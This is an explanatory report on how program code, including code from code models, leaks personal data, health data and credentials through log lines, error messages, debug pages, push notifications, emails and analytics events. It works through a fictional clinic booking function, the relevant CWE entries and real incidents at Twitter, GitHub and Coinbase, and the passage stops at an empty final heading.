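# Sensitive data leaking through notifications, logs and error messages in AI-generated code

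## What counts as a leak through logs, errors and notifications

A program can do what its users want and still disclose data about them. It writes a line to a log file, shows an error message, sends a reminder to a phone or reports an event to an analytics service, and includes a name, a diagnosis or a password that nobody needed there. Human programmers have long made this mistake. So do code models (language models that write or change program code) and coding agents (code models that also read files, run commands and tests, and revise their work over many steps). *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of how 1,114 open-source Android apps handle personal data, found that state-of-the-art models reproduce the risky practices of real apps in the code they generate, and amplify some of them.

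### A booking function that works

Suppose a developer at a clinic asks a code model for a function that books an appointment and reminds the patient the day before. The Python below is a made-up but plausible answer. In it, `db` is the clinic's database, `push` is the service that sends phone notifications, and `analytics` is an outside company that tracks how people use the app.

```python
import logging
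from dataclasses import dataclass
from datetime import timedelta

log = logging.getLogger("booking")

@dataclass
class Patient:
    number: str
    name: str
    email: str
    diagnosis: str
    device: str

def book(patient, slot, db, push, analytics):
    log.info("Booking %s for %s", slot.start, patient)
    try:
        booking_id = db.add_booking(patient, slot)
    except Exception as exc:
        return {"ok": False, "error": str(exc)}
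    push.schedule(patient.device, at=slot.start - timedelta(days=1),
                  text=f"{slot.department} appointment tomorrow at {slot.start:%H:%M}")
    analytics.track("appointment_booked", {"email": patient.email})
    return {"ok": True, "booking_id": booking_id}
```

The function stores the booking, schedules the reminder and returns the booking's number as intended, but it also discloses data at four points.

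The call to `log.info` receives the whole patient object. Python's `@dataclass` gives the class a text form that lists every field, so for an imaginary patient the log file gains a line such as this:

```
Booking 2026-11-03 09:30:00 for Patient(number='P-20417', name='Maria Keller',
email='maria.keller@example.org', diagnosis='breast cancer', device='a81f')
```

If the database rejects the booking, `str(exc)` returns the database's error text to the caller, typically the booking page in someone's browser. That text can include the failed query and the values in it. The reminder, "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30", appears on a phone screen that other people may see. The analytics company needed only a count of bookings, but it learns that the person with a particular email address has an appointment at the clinic.

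At each of these points, a sensitive value moves from a source to a sink. A sensitive value is data whose disclosure harms someone or breaches a duty: personal data, health data, or a credential such as a password or an access key. The source is where the value enters the program, here mostly through the `patient` and `slot` arguments. The sink is where data leaves the program, here through the log call, the returned error text, the notification, or the analytics call. The `return` on the last line is also a sink, but it is harmless because the developer asked for the booking number.

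A secondary channel is any way data leaves a program other than through the result that someone requested and tested. The log, the raw error text and the analytics event all qualify. The appointment reminder is a mixed case. The developer asked for it, so the appointment time is part of the requested result, but the word "Oncology" is excess detail. Some authors call secondary channels "side channels", though elsewhere in security that term usually means working out a secret from a program's running time or power use.

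A functional test runs the code on chosen inputs and checks that it produces the requested result. For this function, it would book a fictitious patient into a free slot, then check that `ok` is true, that the database holds the booking and that the reminder will go out a day ahead. The function passes. The rule that diagnoses must stay out of the log is an unstated obligation, meaning a requirement that applies to the software although it appears in neither the request nor the tests. It may come from law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the American health-privacy law HIPAA, or from the clinic's promises to its patients.

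Two other kinds of disclosure are also called leaks but have different causes. A language model can output a phone number it memorised from its training data, and a coding agent can publish a file of passwords while it works, for instance by committing the file to a public repository. The booking function leaks patients' data later, when the clinic runs it, and the model may never have held any data about those patients.

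### The weakness types and their numbers

Security engineers refer to such mistakes by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Version 5.0, of October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Studies of generated code often report results by CWE number, so a reader who confuses two neighbouring entries will misread the results.

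The broadest entry is MITRE's *CWE-200*, the exposure of sensitive information to an actor not explicitly authorised to have it. It covers all four disclosures in the booking function. MITRE discourages engineers from filing real vulnerabilities under it because people apply it to any loss of confidentiality, even when the disclosure is only a consequence of another mistake, such as a program reading past the end of a memory buffer. CWE-200 and the more specific entries under it are meant for mistakes in code that explicitly manages, stores, transfers or cleans sensitive information.

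Such mistakes can still happen in three different ways. The code may itself put the value into a message that other people will read, as the booking function does with the log line, the notification and the analytics event. A separate error may put it there, which is roughly what happens when the database's error text reaches the booking page. Or a store that rightly holds the value may become readable by accident. A patient database open to the internet is a serious exposure, but the data doesn't get out through a log line or notification, so redacting logs or shortening reminders would not prevent it. MITRE also avoids the word "leak" because programmers use it for memory that a program fails to release. This report uses "leak" because it is handier than "exposure", and always uses it to mean the disclosure of information.

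MITRE calls CWE-200 a "class" and the more specific entries "base" weaknesses, which are detailed enough to suggest particular ways of detecting and preventing them. *CWE-532* covers sensitive information in a log file, and the clinic's `log.info` call is a clear example. One of the entry's examples is nearly the same code. In it, an Android app catches an exception and logs the entire user object, including the user's location. MITRE describes a log as "an additional, less-protected path" to the data. The clinic may have restricted its patient database to medical staff, but that restriction doesn't apply to a copy of the record in a log file.

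Returning the exception text falls under MITRE's *CWE-209*, which covers sensitive information in error messages. The entry distinguishes self-generated messages, which the program's source code constructs, from externally generated ones, which come from the surrounding environment and whose contents the programmer does not directly control. The booking function has elements of both because its code returns text that the database software generates, so a reviewer cannot tell from the line `str(exc)` what it will disclose.

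Error messages and log entries can overlap. MITRE uses one bank-account example for both CWE-209 and CWE-532: a query fails, and the program writes an error message quoting the query to the log. MITRE warns in its commentary about the table and column names, but the query also contains the customer's username and account number. The standard advice for error messages includes recording the details in a log, with a warning never to log passwords. A developer who follows the advice but overlooks the warning moves the sensitive text from the booking page to the log file, replacing a CWE-209 weakness with a CWE-532 weakness.

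MITRE's *CWE-215* covers sensitive information in debugging code. In its example, a web page prints the user's account number if a flag named `debugEnabled` is on. This is harmless on the programmer's own machine but exposes data if someone forgets to turn the flag off before customers use the page. The clinic's log call has no such flag, and its author expects it to run in production. The case would be less clear if the code model had written `log.debug` instead of `log.info`, and MITRE notes that the entry overlaps others. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 101 security-related reports about logging code from 63 open-source projects. In one example, from the data-processing system Hadoop, a statement at "trace" level, the most detailed setting, wrote users' authentication cookies to the log. Anyone who obtained a cookie could take over that user's session.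 Yuan and colleagues compare this to CWE-532, which seems a better fit than CWE-215 because the cookie ends up in a log file whenever the statement runs.

None of these entries covers the notification or the analytics event. The closest match is MITRE's *CWE-201*, which covers data sent to another actor who should not have access to a portion of it. The patient needs the reminder and the analytics company may legitimately count the booking, so the fault in both cases is one extra field. MITRE recommends removing any information that is not necessary to the functionality.

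CWE-117 is the easiest of these entries to misread, because it is also about logs. It describes log injection, also called log forging, in which an attacker supplies text that a program copies into a log without neutralising special characters. In MITRE's main example, a program tries to read a number and logs any input it cannot parse. The attacker submits "twenty-one", an encoded line break, and a false log entry recording that a certain user has logged out. Administrators and monitoring tools can no longer rely on the log, but no confidential data has leaked. MITRE therefore groups CWE-117 with failures to neutralise input, separately from information exposures.

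Preventing forged log entries and keeping sensitive data out of logs are separate problems. In the clinic's log line, the text form that `@dataclass` builds prints a line break inside a name as the two visible characters `\n`, so a patient cannot forge an entry by registering under a name that contains one. The line is safe against this form of log injection but still discloses the diagnosis. In *CWE 117*, a page from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide to secure Python, the corrected example escapes the line break and then logs the rejected username in full. If a user types her password into the username box by mistake, the corrected program will log it.

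Of the 101 reports that Yuan and colleagues collected, only two concern injection, while twenty concern credentials in logs and eleven concern users' private data. Their search terms included "sensitive information", so these proportions describe the sample, not software in general. They list CWE-117, the entry for log injection, as the closest match for stack traces in logs, which disclose a program's internal structure, but they caution that such matches may not be one-to-one. A scanner's count of CWE-117 findings therefore doesn't measure how often code discloses patients' data.

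### Borderline cases

The entries so far do not define who may see a value. MITRE's *CWE-359*, on private personal information, comes closest. It covers access by anyone who lacks explicit authorisation, or who lacks the implicit consent of the person the data describe. Combined with the terms from the booking example, this gives a working definition: a program leaks when a secondary channel carries a sensitive value to someone without that authorisation or consent.

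A log line containing Maria Keller's diagnosis is a leak even if only the clinic's system administrators can read the log. They have permission to open the file, but the definition depends on permission to have the information, and an administrator doesn't need to know a patient's diagnosis to keep the server running. MITRE adds that restricted access "does not guarantee that the individuals who do have access can be trusted", and cites the AOL employee who in 2004 sold about 92 million customer email addresses to a spammer. The line is not a leak if everyone who can read the log may also see diagnoses, as in a small practice where the doctor runs the server herself, but it becomes one if she forwards her logs to an outside monitoring company. This fits a Java coding rule that MITRE lists beside the entry: "Do not log sensitive information outside a trust boundary." The clinic does have a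 legitimate interest in keeping records, because it needs them to investigate suspicious bookings, but a booking number would serve that purpose without the diagnosis.

Suppose the developer then logs `patient.number` instead of the whole object, so the line reads "Booking 09:30 for P-20417". An outsider who has only the log can't tell who P-20417 is, but a receptionist with the patient list can see that it is Maria Keller. MITRE makes a similar point about student numbers, which are usually not private because no public list connects them to a student's details, but which become private if the school generates them from social security numbers. Patient numbers built from dates of birth would be private for the same reason. If the log line also names the department, a colleague who saw her in the oncology waiting room at 09:30 can work out that the number is hers and then recognize her in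 every other line that contains it. Logging the number is much better than logging the record, but whether the number is sensitive depends on who reads the log and what else they can look up.

A patient with appointments in several departments may turn on a setting that shows the department in each reminder. The word "Oncology" on her screen is then not a leak, even if a relative glances at the phone, because she asked for it and agreed to have it there. The booking function has no such setting and sends the department to everybody, so it leaks for each patient who never asked. A setting that the code ignores would be no better. The real vulnerabilities that MITRE lists under CWE-201 include a collaboration platform that did not honour a "show email address" setting in one of its responses.

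The consent has to come from the patient. If the developer had asked for the department in every reminder, a functional test could check that it appears. But MITRE notes that the law may prohibit an exposure even when the developer intends it. In that case the model's code does what the developer requested, and someone has to change the request.

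## How data gets into log lines and error messages

The clinic's booking function writes Maria Keller's diagnosis to a log because it passes the whole patient object to a logging call. A careful reviewer can spot that line, but other leaks are harder to find because the cause may be in another file, the database software or the web server's settings. Some involve no logging call.

### Log calls that record too much

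The patient object prints its fields only because of `@dataclass`. Without it, Python would print the class's name and a memory address, which reveal nothing about the patient. A developer who adds `@dataclass` later can therefore turn a harmless log line into a leak by editing a different file, months after someone reviewed the line. Configuration objects carry the same risk:

```python
settings = load_settings()        # includes the database password
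log.info("Starting with %s", settings)
```

Yuan and colleagues describe a leak in Apache Samza, a system for processing streams of data. Its `MapConfig` class used the full configuration map as its text form, so passwords, API keys and database connection strings appeared in plain text in the logs and the application's user interface. Someone who finds a database password in a log may be able to open the database directly, bypassing the application's checks.

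Developers who want to reproduce a fault often log the entire request that caused it. In Flask, a Python web framework, that takes a few lines:

```python
@app.before_request
def log_request():
    log.info("%s %s %s", request.path, dict(request.headers),
             request.get_data(as_text=True))
```

The body of a logged request contains whatever the user typed into the form, and the headers usually contain the cookie or token that identifies the user. Anyone with access to the log can read the form and take over the session. If the developer logs responses too, the log will also contain each patient record the server sends to a doctor's browser.

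Passwords can end up in logs even at companies that store them properly. These companies keep only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is very hard to reverse. But the browser normally sends the password itself, and the server holds it in readable form until it has computed the hash. A log call that runs before then can record it.

Twitter and GitHub both found readable passwords in their internal logs in 2018, although both hashed passwords with bcrypt, a well-regarded hash function. At Twitter, "passwords were written to an internal log before completing the hashing process", according to a statement by its chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, quoted in Krebs on Security (2018). Twitter found the error itself, removed the passwords and saw no sign of misuse. It still urged all its users to consider changing their passwords, according to *Twitter Warns 336 Million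 Users to Change Their Passwords* (Vanian, 2018). Twitter did not disclose how many passwords the log had held, but an unnamed source told Reuters that the number was "substantial". *Twitter urges its 330 million users to change passwords* (Paganini, 2018) reports the source's comment and adds that the exposure may have lasted several months.

GitHub had written to some of its users a few days earlier. In a statement that Kovacs quotes in *GitHub Exposed Passwords of Some Users*, the company blamed a "recently introduced bug" that recorded passwords "when users initiated a password reset". It said that the public, other users and most of its staff never had access to those logs. Neither statement identifies the faulty code, so the log call may have recorded a whole request or only the password field. Meta was later fined after a similar discovery.

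Web addresses are another route into the log, because web servers commonly record the address of every request. This code puts a secret into one:

```python
token = secrets.token_urlsafe()
link = f"https://clinic.example/reset?token={token}"
mail.send(patient.email, f"Choose a new password: {link}")
```

When the patient opens the link, the server writes the token to its access log. Anyone who reads that log can set the patient's password until the patient uses the token or it expires.

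The sign-up form at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase leaked passwords into a server log. According to Coinbase's *Post Mortem* (2019), the page's HTML did not specify how to send the form, because a JavaScript program in the browser normally handled this. If the program failed to load, the browser used its default method, GET, which appends the fields to the address, so the web server logged the name, email address and proposed password. Coinbase notified 3,420 customers, all of whom had later registered with the same password. That count excludes people who gave up or chose a different password on the second attempt, although the log would have held their details too.

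Coinbase fixed the form by switching it to POST, which sends the fields in the request body. Its servers do not log request bodies. The request logger shown above would still have logged the passwords.

### Error messages, debug pages and crash reports

The booking function returns the database's error text to the browser. Suppose the developer stops doing that and logs the text instead, in the part of the program that registers new patients. The clinic uses SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases:

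```python
try:
    connection.execute(insert_patient, vars(patient))
except StatementError as exc:
    log.error("Could not save patient: %s", exc)
```

If Maria Keller has registered no device for reminders and the database insists on one, the log gains an entry along these lines:

```
null value in column "device" violates not-null constraint
DETAIL: Failing row contains (P-20417, Maria Keller, ..., breast cancer, null).
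[SQL: INSERT INTO patients ...]
[parameters: {'name': 'Maria Keller', ..., 'diagnosis': 'breast cancer', ...}]
```

The diagnosis appears twice. SQLAlchemy's exception includes the failed statement and its parameters to give the developer context, according to the *exception documentation*. It also wraps the original PostgreSQL error, which quotes the row. Turning off the parameters in SQLAlchemy would not remove the quoted row.

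PostgreSQL's *CVE-2014-8161* describes constraint errors that displayed columns the database user had no right to see. *CVE-2014-8161 postgresql* (Kaigorodov, 2015) describes the worst case, in which a user who could change one column and read none could collect the values of every other column by provoking errors. PostgreSQL has since fixed the flaw, but the fix does not help the clinic, because the application connects through an account that may read the whole patient table and the database cannot check who will later read the error.

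Database software also keeps its own logs. SQLAlchemy logs no queries by default, but it records them at the "info" level and also records the returned rows at the "debug" level. A developer who turns on "debug" for an afternoon to study a slow page may copy hundreds of patient records into the log. According to MySQL's *Passwords and Logging*, the MySQL database server keeps passwords in commands such as `CREATE USER` out of its statement logs. That protection covers only commands that set passwords, so it doesn't hide a diagnosis in an `INSERT` command.

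Web frameworks add a further risk through their debug mode. In Django, a widely used Python framework, one setting controls it:

```python
# settings.py
DEBUG = True
```

When Django's `DEBUG` setting is on, a visitor who triggers an error sees a detailed report instead of a generic error page. By default, the report includes the stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the error), the local variables of each function in the chain, and the contents of the request, according to Django's *How to manage error reporting*. This saves programmers a lot of time on their own machines, but on a public site it exposes the data to any stranger who can make a page fail. Developers can mark variables as sensitive so that Django replaces their values with stars, but by default this works only when `DEBUG` is off, so the marked variables still appear in full in the report that strangers can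 see.

Turning the setting off moves the details to another reader. Visitors get a plain error page, and Django emails a report to the site's administrators. This version of the booking function has no log call and returns no error text:

```python
def book(patient, slot, db):
    booking_id = db.add_booking(patient, slot)
    return {"ok": True, "booking_id": booking_id}
```

If the database rejects the booking, Django records the local variables, including `patient`, whose text form lists the diagnosis. Commercial crash reporters can also collect local variables and send them to the vendor's servers.

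Django's developers warn that "it's nearly impossible to guarantee that sensitive data won't leak into an error report". They advise against sending reports unencrypted, such as by email, although email is Django's standard way of delivering them. Data can leak partly because marking a variable as sensitive protects it only inside the function where the developer marked it. A Django bug report showed sensitive data being emailed to administrators despite the marks, because other functions held the same data.

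### Debugging statements left behind

The simplest mechanism is a temporary line that somebody forgets:

```python
def add_booking(patient, slot):
    print("DEBUG patient:", patient)    # remove before release
```

Developers add log statements as they update an app and often leave them in the code after they are no longer needed, according to *Catamaran*, a study of logging in Android apps by Hou, Chong and colleagues. Data can also reach the logs through a plain `print`, which may look safer than a log call because it names no log. On a server, the hosting software usually captures everything a program prints and stores it with the other logs. Yuan and colleagues describe such a case in Apache Commons Net, a Java networking library that printed stack traces to the standard error stream.

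On a phone, other apps may be able to read the logs. Android apps write to a shared log, and before Android 4.1 any app with a particular permission could read all of it. Since then, access has been limited to pre-installed apps, but Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 81 per cent of 3,154 such apps read the log. They also list a flaw in a ZTE phone that put phone numbers and text messages into the logs. An app that writes its log to a file in shared storage exposes it to every other app on the phone.

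### Four categories from real projects

Yuan and colleagues sort insecure logging code into four categories and ten patterns, which they derived from 16 research papers, 13 CWE entries and 19 published vulnerabilities. They then assigned each of their 101 reports from open-source projects to one of these patterns, and none required a new pattern.

| Category | Patterns, with number of reports | A disclosure from a real project |
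|---|---|---|
| Insecure log storage and access control (13) | Log injection (2), publicly accessible logs (1), insecure logging level (10) | Apache Camel logged the commands it ran, with their arguments, at the routine "info" level |
| Sensitive information exposure (38) | Credentials (20), configuration data (7), users' private data (11) | Apache Zeppelin logged an encrypted user key together with the initialisation vector, a second value used in decrypting it |
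| Improper redaction or masking (43) | Missing masking (36), faulty masking (7) | Apache Hive logged database queries before the step that removes confidential details |
| Error and exception messages (7) | Exception text (5), stack traces (2) | Apache Hive built exception messages that contained whole rows of users' data |

Hive's query redaction and Twitter's hashing both worked, but each system wrote the log entry before applying its safeguard. The messaging system Apache Kafka had a subtler flaw. It hid the values of password settings but also logged a warning about any setting it did not recognise, so if an administrator misspelled the name of a password setting, the warning printed the password.

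The counts in the table are somewhat uncertain because the categories overlap. For example, Zeppelin's log line exposes a credential, but it also lacks masking, so it could fit either category. Two of the researchers classified the reports independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but another team might classify them differently and not find masking to be the largest category. The one report under "publicly accessible logs" doesn't seem to belong in the set, because it concerns Kafka's message log, which stores messages for delivery to other programs, rather than a record of what the software was doing.

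The taxonomy also starts from logging code and its configuration. Coinbase's mistake was in an HTML form, so searching the company's log statements would not have found it.

### Where one log line ends up

In a company with several servers, the booking program typically writes the line with Maria Keller's diagnosis to a file on its own server. A log collector, a small program that runs alongside it, reads each new line and sends it to a central system, and may keep a temporary copy in case the connection fails. The central system builds a search index so that staff can search the logs of all servers at once. A developer searching the logs for a different patient called Keller will also find Maria's diagnosis.

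Overnight, a backup job copies the log files and the index. The clinic may also forward its logs to an outside monitoring company, which has its own index, backups and staff. If the line triggers an alert, its text may appear in an email or chat channel. By the next morning there could be eight or ten copies, managed by different people and due for deletion on different dates.

After fixing its form, Coinbase traced "all the places where these logs might have ended up", which included a logging system hosted at Amazon Web Services and a few outside log-analysis providers.

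Correcting the code stops new leaks but doesn't remove the lines already logged. To remove them, the clinic has to find every copy, and a search for "breast cancer" will miss any copy that a program has shortened, encoded or compressed. Data in logging systems and backups is hard to edit, so deleting one line can mean rewriting a whole archive. Some organisations deliberately make their backups unalterable so that an intruder can't erase evidence. The outside company also has to find and delete the copies on its own systems, and the clinic has to trust that it has done so.

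Twitter, GitHub and Coinbase could also have users change their passwords, since the old ones would then stop working on those sites. GitHub and Coinbase required affected users to do this. A patient can't change her diagnosis, so the clinic must either delete every copy or wait until the last one expires.

### Why the clinic still needs its logs

Nobody could maintain a program for long without logs, even though logging nothing would avoid most of these leaks. Developers and operators use logs to find faults, study performance, monitor systems and carry out security audits, as Yuan and colleagues note. Error reports matter for the same reason. Django's developers point out that when debug mode is off, the people who run a site never see its errors unless they arrange to collect them.

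Sensitive values do little to explain most faults. If bookings fail, the developer needs the time, the type of error, the name of the constraint and a booking or patient number. If she suspects a problem in the record itself, she can use the number to open it in the database, where the clinic's access rules apply. Maria Keller's failed registration is harder to investigate because the database rejected her record, leaving nothing to look up. The rejected values may be the only clue to what went wrong. A developer therefore has a good reason to log them, though she would rarely need the diagnosis to explain a missing device.

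Security staff depend on logs most after a leak. Coinbase audits access to its logging systems, so it could tell customers that it had found no unauthorised access to the passwords. Security Boulevard's *Unspecified GitHub bug internally exposes passwords in plaintext* (2018) quotes an email saying that GitHub discovered its bug "during the course of regular auditing". Without a record of who had opened the logs, both companies would have had little basis for judging whether anyone had seen the passwords.

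## How data gets into notifications, emails and analytics events

The clinic can cut a log line down to a booking number without any patient noticing, but it can't do the same to a reminder, which has to tell the patient something. Notifications and emails, which are often the feature the developer asked for, leak data when they contain more than the recipient needs or when somebody else reads them. Analytics events are more like log lines, except that they go to an outside company from the start.

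### The path of a push notification

When the booking function calls `push.schedule`, the reminder doesn't travel straight from the clinic to Maria Keller's phone. It passes through Apple's or Google's servers. An app could stay awake and check for messages itself, but this drains the battery, so most developers use the delivery services that Apple runs for iPhones and Google for Android phones. Samarin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Medium is the Message*, trace the route through Google's service, Firebase Cloud Messaging (FCM). The clinic's server might send FCM a request like this one, slightly simplified:

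```json
{
  "token": "a81f",
  "notification": {
    "title": "Riverside Clinic",
    "body": "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30"
  },
  "data": {"patient": "P-20417", "screen": "oncology/bookings"}
}
```

The push token is an address for one app on one phone. When Maria first opened the app, it obtained the token and passed it to the clinic, which keeps it in `patient.device`. The phone displays the title and body. The `data` part goes to the app, which might use it to open the right screen when she taps the notification.

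The clinic's server can read all of this. Encryption protects the message on its way to Google and again on its way to the phone, but Google's servers hold it in readable form in between, including the `data` part that patients never see. Google's *Secure Your Message Data with End-to-End Encryption* distinguishes this point-to-point protection from end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the receiving app can decode the message. If the phone is off, FCM by default keeps the message for later delivery. If the clinic hires a notification company such as OneSignal or Airship, that company can read the message too, and Google still can, because these companies use FCM to reach Android phones.

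The phone's operating system receives the message and displays a standard notification itself, so the app cannot change the text first. According to Apple's *Setting up a remote notification server*, Apple manages everything between the developer's server and the app, including the display. The title and body appear on the lock screen, where anyone nearby can read them unless the phone's owner has hidden previews.

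The phone may also store the notifications it has displayed. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reports that the FBI recovered incoming messages of the encrypted messaging app Signal from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been removed, according to people who attended a recent trial in Texas. The copies were in the phone's notification database. Investigators needed the phone itself and specialised software to get them.

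Apple released a fix in April 2026. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) attributes the fault to "a logging issue" that could leave notifications marked for deletion on phones. The note doesn't mention the trial, but 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* links the fix to the trial and adds that the update also deletes copies already saved. Since the fix concerns notifications marked for deletion, a phone may still store those its owner never cleared.

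### Keeping the text from Apple and Google

Developers have two ways to use a push service without showing it the message. One is to send an almost empty push that only wakes the app:

```json
{"token": "a81f", "data": {"notice": "n-58213"}}
```

The app then connects to the clinic's server, proves that it is acting for Maria, asks for notice n-58213 and displays the text it gets back. Samarin and colleagues call this "push-to-sync" and recommend it. The notice number has to be new each time, because a patient number in its place would identify her in every message. The drawback is that an app typically has only a few seconds to show a notification, and on a poor connection the text may not arrive in time. Google suggests showing a generic line in that case, such as "You have a new message", and replacing it once the app has the content.

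The other way is to encrypt the reminder on the clinic's server so that only Maria's app can decrypt it. On Android, this works only if the whole message is sent in the `data` part, because the operating system would display an encrypted title or body as gibberish. On an iPhone, a small app extension receives the notification before it appears and has about 30 seconds to decrypt it, according to Apple's *Modifying content in newly delivered notifications*. If the extension never returns a result, the phone displays the original text, so Apple's example uses "(Encrypted)" as that text. A developer who uses "Oncology appointment tomorrow" instead reveals the appointment to Apple, which receives the original text with every message.

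| Who can read the reminder | Ordinary notification | Empty push, then fetch | Encrypted payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's server | Title, body and data | Title, body and data | Title, body and data |
| Apple or Google | Title, body and data | The notice number | The encrypted text and any placeholder |
| The operating system, on arrival | Title, body and data | The notice number | The encrypted text and any placeholder |
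| Anyone who sees the lock screen | Title and body | Whatever the app displays | Whatever the app displays |
| Anyone who extracts the stored history | Title and body | Whatever the app displayed | Whatever the app displayed |

Neither method changes the last two rows. Samarin and colleagues found that Signal's pushes on Android were empty, so Google never received the messages. Empty pushes don't protect text that a notification then displays, and the FBI found such text on the iPhone. Signal also has a setting that keeps message content out of notifications.

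With either method, Apple or Google still learns which app received a push, and when. The booking function sends its reminder one day before the appointment, so someone who knows this rule can infer an appointment at 09:30 on Tuesday from even an empty push at 09:30 on Monday. The clinic could hide the appointment time by sending all its reminders at 17:00 instead.

### What messaging apps disclosed

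In early 2023, Samarin and colleagues tested whether apps that advertise privacy expose users' data to Google. They chose 21 messaging apps that each had at least a million installations and mentioned privacy or security in their descriptions. They installed each app on two phones, sent messages from one to the other, and recorded what the second phone received from Google's Firebase Cloud Messaging (FCM). Briar did not use FCM and checked for messages itself.

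Of the other 20 apps, 11 sent personal data that Google could read. Ten disclosed user identifiers, seven disclosed names, three disclosed device or app identifiers and two disclosed phone numbers. Skype (in its default mode), Discord, WeChat and JusTalk disclosed the text of the messages. JusTalk's makers claimed end-to-end encryption for all personal data, but the test message "Hello Dustin! How are you doing?" arrived in plain text beside the sender's name. None of the 11 apps' privacy disclosures specifically mentioned the data the researchers saw going to Google.

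The other 16 apps kept the message text from Google, eight by encrypting it and eight by using push-to-sync, but seven of them still sent data about the people involved. Viber and Comera, for example, used push-to-sync but included a phone number in the push. A developer can choose a sound method and still undo part of its protection by adding one convenient field, as the clinic would if it sent a patient number instead of a fresh notice number.

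These results are more than three years old, and individual apps may have changed. They come from a small sample of messaging apps, so they don't show how common the problem is in apps from clinics or banks. But the makers of these messaging apps had promised privacy and had more reason than most to protect the text, so it seems unlikely that ordinary apps did better.

The two platforms gave developers opposite advice. Google's Android developer blog told them to "send as much data as possible" in the push and mentioned encryption as an option. An archived Apple guide told them to leave out customer information unless it was encrypted or useless outside the app. Google's documentation now recommends end-to-end encryption for chat messages and authentication, but still describes the ordinary protection as suitable for the vast majority of apps. A developer could easily assume that this includes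 apps that send appointment reminders.

### Requests from the authorities

Governments can demand the notification data that Apple and Google hold. US senator Ron Wyden made this public in December 2023. According to his letter, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Governments Spying on Apple and Google Users, Says Senator*, the companies receive the time of each notification, the app and account it is for, and sometimes the displayed text. Samarin and colleagues describe a case in which investigators obtained a push token from the messaging app TeleGuard. An FBI agent then asked Google about the token and received account names and IP addresses.

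Apple's *Push Token Requests* lists 70 requests worldwide for the second half of 2022, the first period for which Apple could disclose them. For the second half of 2025, it lists 489 requests, of which 290 came from the United Kingdom and 192 from the United States. Apple supplied data in 332 cases. The number of tokens named in the requests rose much less, from 794 to 867, so the number of phones affected grew less than the number of requests.

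Apple says that these requests generally seek the name, physical address and email address of the account behind a push token. Information Age's *Apple hands Australian notification data to law enforcement*, on the first such disclosure to Australian police, suggests that the data could also help recover the text of notifications. Apple's figures don't show whether it could, but they do show that a push token can lead to a person's name. The clinic's log line about Maria's booking included `device='a81f'`, so deleting her name and email address would still leave a value that Apple or Google can trace to her.

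### Emails that reach the wrong people

An email can leak through its subject, its recipients or its body. This call, which tells patients about new opening hours, leaks through two of them:

```python
mail.send(
    to=[p.email for p in patients],
    subject="Breast cancer clinic: new opening hours",
    body=text,
)
```

Every patient can see the email addresses of all the others, many of which contain a full name, and the subject line reveals the diagnosis. The safer version sends each patient a separate message with the subject "New opening hours". Putting the addresses in the blind-copy field would also hide them, but then the patients' privacy depends on the developer picking the right field every time.

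Subject lines need more care than the body because more people see them. Mail programs show them in the message list and in lock screen notifications, and common email encryption methods leave them readable. The body is safer only if the patient alone opens the mailbox. Couples share addresses, parents read their children's mail, and an employer may have access to a work account.

Code can also choose the wrong recipient while trying to be robust:

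```python
recipient = patient.email or account.email
mail.send(to=[recipient], subject="Your test results", body=results)
```

If the patient has no email address on file, the results go to the account owner. This is reasonable when the patient is a small child and the owner is the child's mother, but it is a serious leak when the patient is an adult and the owner is a former partner who once booked an appointment for her. A mistyped address can also send results to the wrong person, so the clinic should confirm a new address before sending medical information there. Copying in the front desk "for the record" puts the results in a mailbox that several receptionists read.

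A password-reset email has to include the reset link, so the link is exposed to anyone who can read a shared mailbox, just as it would be in a server log. A short expiry time and a link that works only once limit the damage. Emailing a new password is worse, because the password in the mailbox keeps working until the patient changes it.

The reset form can also reveal who is a patient. If it shows "No account exists for this address" for unregistered addresses and "We have sent you a link" for registered ones, anyone can type in a colleague's address and find out whether she attends the clinic. Showing the same message in both cases avoids this, but leaves some patients wondering why no email arrives.

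### Analytics without an explicit call

The booking function's analytics leak is easy to see, because the code names the email address as a property of the event. Web pages can send the same information with no such line. Many analytics scripts record the address and title of each page by default, so the clinic's page needs only this:

```html
<title>Oncology: appointment for Maria Keller</title>
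<script src="https://analytics.example/collect.js"></script>
```

When Maria opens the page, the analytics company might receive the following event:

```json
{
  "event": "page_view",
  "url": "https://clinic.example/oncology/book?email=maria.keller@example.org",
  "title": "Oncology: appointment for Maria Keller",
  "visitor": "7f3c0e"
}
```

An analytics script can send a page's title and URL to the analytics company, even if the developer wrote the title for the browser tab and put an email address in the URL to fill in a form. If the page for choosing a new password loads the same script, the company also receives the reset token in that page's URL. Some analytics products also record every click with the text of the button, or even what visitors type. A click on a button labelled "Book chemotherapy" then discloses the visitor's treatment.

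Even if Maria's name and email address were removed from this page, the company could still identify her. The script gives her browser a lasting identifier, here `7f3c0e`, and a single event containing her email address on any other page links that identifier to her. The company can then attach her name to each visit to the oncology pages, including earlier ones. The US Federal Trade Commission and the US health department have both addressed disclosures of this kind.

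Phone apps can also leak data when their own code contains no instruction to send it. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* describes software kits that developers add to apps for advertising or analytics, and that read data the app has stored on the phone and send it to their own servers. The paper's automated analysis of 9,875 popular Android apps found sensitive data flowing to the network in 846 of them, about 9 per cent. Two researchers checked 90 of these flows by hand and judged 90 per cent correct. The count includes data that apps send to their own makers, so the share that leaks to analytics companies must be lower. But the analysis failed on nearly a third of the apps selected, mostly because large ones took too long, and large apps may well contain more of these kits.

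The study's simplest example is a bookmarking feature that saves a web address containing `email=alice@example.com`. The bookmark works just as well if the app removes that part before saving the address. Similarly, the clinic could send `appointment_booked` from its server with no properties and still count bookings, but it could no longer follow a visitor through the booking form and see where she gave up. If the clinic wants only the count, it can query its own database without using an analytics company.

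### Three ways to write the reminder

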